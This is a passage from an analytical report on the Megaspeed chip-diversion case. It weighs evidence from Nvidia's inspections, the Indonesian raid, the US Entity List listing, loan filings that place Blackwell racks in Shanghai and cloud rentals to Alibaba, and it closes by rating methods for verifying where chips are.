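Nvidia said all this while refusing to sell to the company. It could have stopped supplying Megaspeed because of the government investigation and still believed that the chips were in place. But readers who knew about the "no sell" list would have given the assurances less weight. The change from an unqualified confirmation to "substantially" also matters, because even 1% of 136,000 chips is 1,360, more than in all but a few of the smuggling cases described earlier.

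Another reason to want an independent count is that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had a personal tie to Alice Huang, the head of Megaspeed, a customer Nvidia was supposed to be checking. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with her, and Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month. The two are not related. None of this shows that he influenced how Nvidia vetted Megaspeed or what its inspectors reported. Companies normally handle such conflicts by keeping the person out of the decision and having someone else review it.

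### The empty racks in Indonesia

Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of PT Megaspeed International Indonesia at the FBI's request. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reports that the police found server racks but no GPUs, and that the racks appeared never to have been unpacked or used. The source was a senior Indonesian official who was not authorised to speak and asked for anonymity.

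The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believe much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. The police declined to comment. The search is reasonably good evidence that Megaspeed never installed chips at that site, but the alleged route is much more doubtful. According to Singapore, the servers went to Malaysia, so they would have had to travel on to Indonesia before reaching China. In complete racks of 72, the 50,000 missing chips would weigh about 1,000 tonnes, too much for private jets to have carried more than a small part. Boards without their racks would weigh far less, and removing them would leave empty racks behind, but it would be odd to find those racks still packed if someone had just removed the boards.

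Company records list this subsidiary's address in a Jakarta office building, but Soeriaatmadja found that it was not on the tenant list and worked from another data centre company's office there. It also rents space on an industrial estate outside the city. He visited in November 2026, after the search.

The Malaysian authorities were still at an earlier stage. The trade ministry said in December 2025 that there was no clear evidence of violations, but evidently nobody had yet compared the exports with the imports. By 13 November 2026 the ministry was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The ministry added that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix.

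### Who controls Megaspeed

The share register lists Tan as the owner. For *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Straits Times reporters Cheong and Lim (2025) went to the address of his company Monster Investment and found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company. They could not establish where Tan was. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed's executives are mostly based in China and its chief executive, whom the letter calls James Tan, lives in Shanghai. C4ADS wrote in September 2026 that Megaspeed's beneficial owners "may have ties" to China, and its published summary makes no stronger claim about them.

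Singapore's investigation produced stronger evidence. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Alice Huang was "one of the key controllers" of Megaspeed when it investigated her in 2025, more than a year after her company had sold the shares. Police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role. If the ministry and police are right, Nvidia's statement about shareholders could be accurate and still omit someone who helped control the company.

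This does not prove that Megaspeed is legally Chinese. The licence rule depends on where a company is headquartered, and Alice Huang is a Hong Kong resident, not a company. To apply the rule, officials would need to show that Megaspeed was actually run from China or that Tan was acting for a Chinese company. If they did, every advanced chip Megaspeed bought after November 2023 would have needed a licence, even if all 136,000 were still in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed says it is a Singaporean company and complies with US export controls.

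In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Megaspeed has said she left the company in August 2025. The Singaporean inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues.

The ministry says that part of the difficulty was limited cooperation from Super Micro, which supplied servers relevant to the inquiry. Singapore asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September, and says it has received little. The ministry has an interest in explaining why it charged nobody in this case, but the underlying problem is real. To prove that a declaration was false, Singapore needed to know where the servers ended up, and the minister said in the Ministry of Home Affairs'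 *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, from March 2025, that "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

### The official position in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the two American departments confirmed the criminal investigation. They promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether any occurred. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no report of charges against Megaspeed as of 24 November.

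On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven are diverting, or will divert, advanced computing goods to unauthorised uses or users. It does not state that diversion occurred, and the legal test for listing does not require proof that it did. The seven companies now need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and their applications face a presumption of denial.

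The listing rule gives "7Road International" as another name for the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies, so officials consider the Chinese origin relevant, though an old name doesn't prove Chinese control today. Bot Mutiny cites press reports that another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

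Some advocates of strict controls doubted the listing would work, because it lacked a footnote that BIS often adds to cover goods made abroad. BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced chip was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports.

The listing came 17 months after the end-use check. Lack of evidence was not the only reason for the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other departments had been pushing for the listing and that "Commerce had the pen". President Trump defended his Commerce Secretary as careful not to upset China. So the listing date is a poor guide to when the evidence became strong enough.

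### Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre

Four days later, Bloomberg reported on hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre that it links to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes filings by a bank that had lent 96 million yuan ($14 million) to a company called Shanghai Shuoyao. The collateral included a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, and the filings gave its serial number.

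According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), the reporters entered that number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte would not say who had first bought it. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips at the site when it took out a loan in late 2025.

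Loan papers are good evidence because a lender wants to be able to find and seize the collateral. The match with the warranty database makes it unlikely that Shuoyao invented the rack. Indosat paid about $3 million for each of its Blackwell racks, so a $14 million loan suggests that Shuoyao either pledged more than this one rack or paid far above the normal price.

The filings do not show that Megaspeed supplied any of it. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", and Stan reports that the rack's route to China is unclear. The rack is also unlikely to have come from Megaspeed's main purchases, because it is a GB300, and server makers delivered the first of those in July 2025, after Megaspeed's spring buying and after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. It could have come from the November 2025 batch or from a different buyer. Gigabyte's sales records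 could settle this, and American investigators are better able than reporters to obtain them. Even if all the hardware in both sets of documents had come from Megaspeed, it would amount to a few hundred chips out of 50,000.

A year earlier, in December 2025, Bloomberg had reported that a Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed was advertising jobs near the Shanghai site for people to work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. The advertisements suggested that such chips were there or on their way. The loan papers later confirmed that the chips were there, but not who had brought them.

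### The cloud customers

Cryptopolitan reports that Megaspeed leases Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many sites in Southeast Asia. The New York Times found that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. US rules did not generally forbid such rentals until November 2026. Nobody has published contracts, usage logs or bills, so the number of chips Alibaba uses and the work it does on them remain unknown.

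Through these rentals, a Chinese company could have been using chips all along that never moved, whereas the usual worry in this case is that chips were sent to China. Even a perfect inventory would not reveal this use, because every chip would be accounted for. The rentals may also innocently explain where the money came from, since a large customer's commitment to rent for several years can persuade lenders to finance hardware. If Alibaba's commitments financed the chips, officials would want to know whether Megaspeed was an independent provider or was buying on Alibaba's behalf, and the contracts would help to show which.

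### Which evidence warned first

The earliest warning signs were in company records, which showed by the end of 2023 that Megaspeed had Chinese origins, had changed owners twice in a year and had very little cash. There is no sign that anyone outside the company acted on them then. The first known official suspicion came from Commerce's monitoring in 2024. The first public measure of the problem came from customs data in late 2025, when most of the chips had been in Southeast Asia for at least six months.

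Nvidia's visits were the most reassuring evidence and the least complete. If the reported count is right, its staff did find tens of thousands of chips, but each server they saw in place made the total look better than it was. Nobody outside Nvidia could compare the count with Megaspeed's imports until Bloomberg compiled the import figures.

In their 2026 study of verification methods, Avellar and Grunewald rate how effective each method would be, using their own judgement rather than tests.

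| Method | Their rating | In the Megaspeed case |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location | High | Nobody reported using it |
| Physical inspection | High | Found many chips, left the total open |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Would have raised the ownership history |
| Comparing orders with the business | Low | Would have raised the lack of cash |

Megaspeed's case is mostly consistent with this ranking, even though the two lower-rated methods could have raised questions in 2023 and the inspections of 2025 settled very little. The business check is rated low because a company with a plausible line of work can pass it, and Megaspeed called itself a cloud provider. Its bank balance stood out, but an investor's letter might have explained that too. The high rating for inspections assumes that the inspector has a list of serial numbers and tests whether the machines run. The published accounts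 of Nvidia's visits mention neither serial numbers nor tests, and the BIS officers in Singapore could not count the servers because they were in another country.

Location checks might have helped a great deal. If every chip had to respond to a landmark server, officials would have known by the summer of 2025 how many had never responded, and which serial numbers to ask for. Chips still in boxes would not have responded either, so someone would still have had to check in person. The checks would not have flagged the chips that Alibaba rents, because their replies would have been valid and correctly placed them in Malaysia or Indonesia.

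A single case cannot test the ratings, especially one that became famous because so much about it looked wrong. Many young cloud companies had little cash in 2023 and ordered thousands of chips with borrowed money. To find out whether the cheap checks deserve a higher rating, someone would have to run them on all of those companies and count how many honest ones the checks would have delayed.
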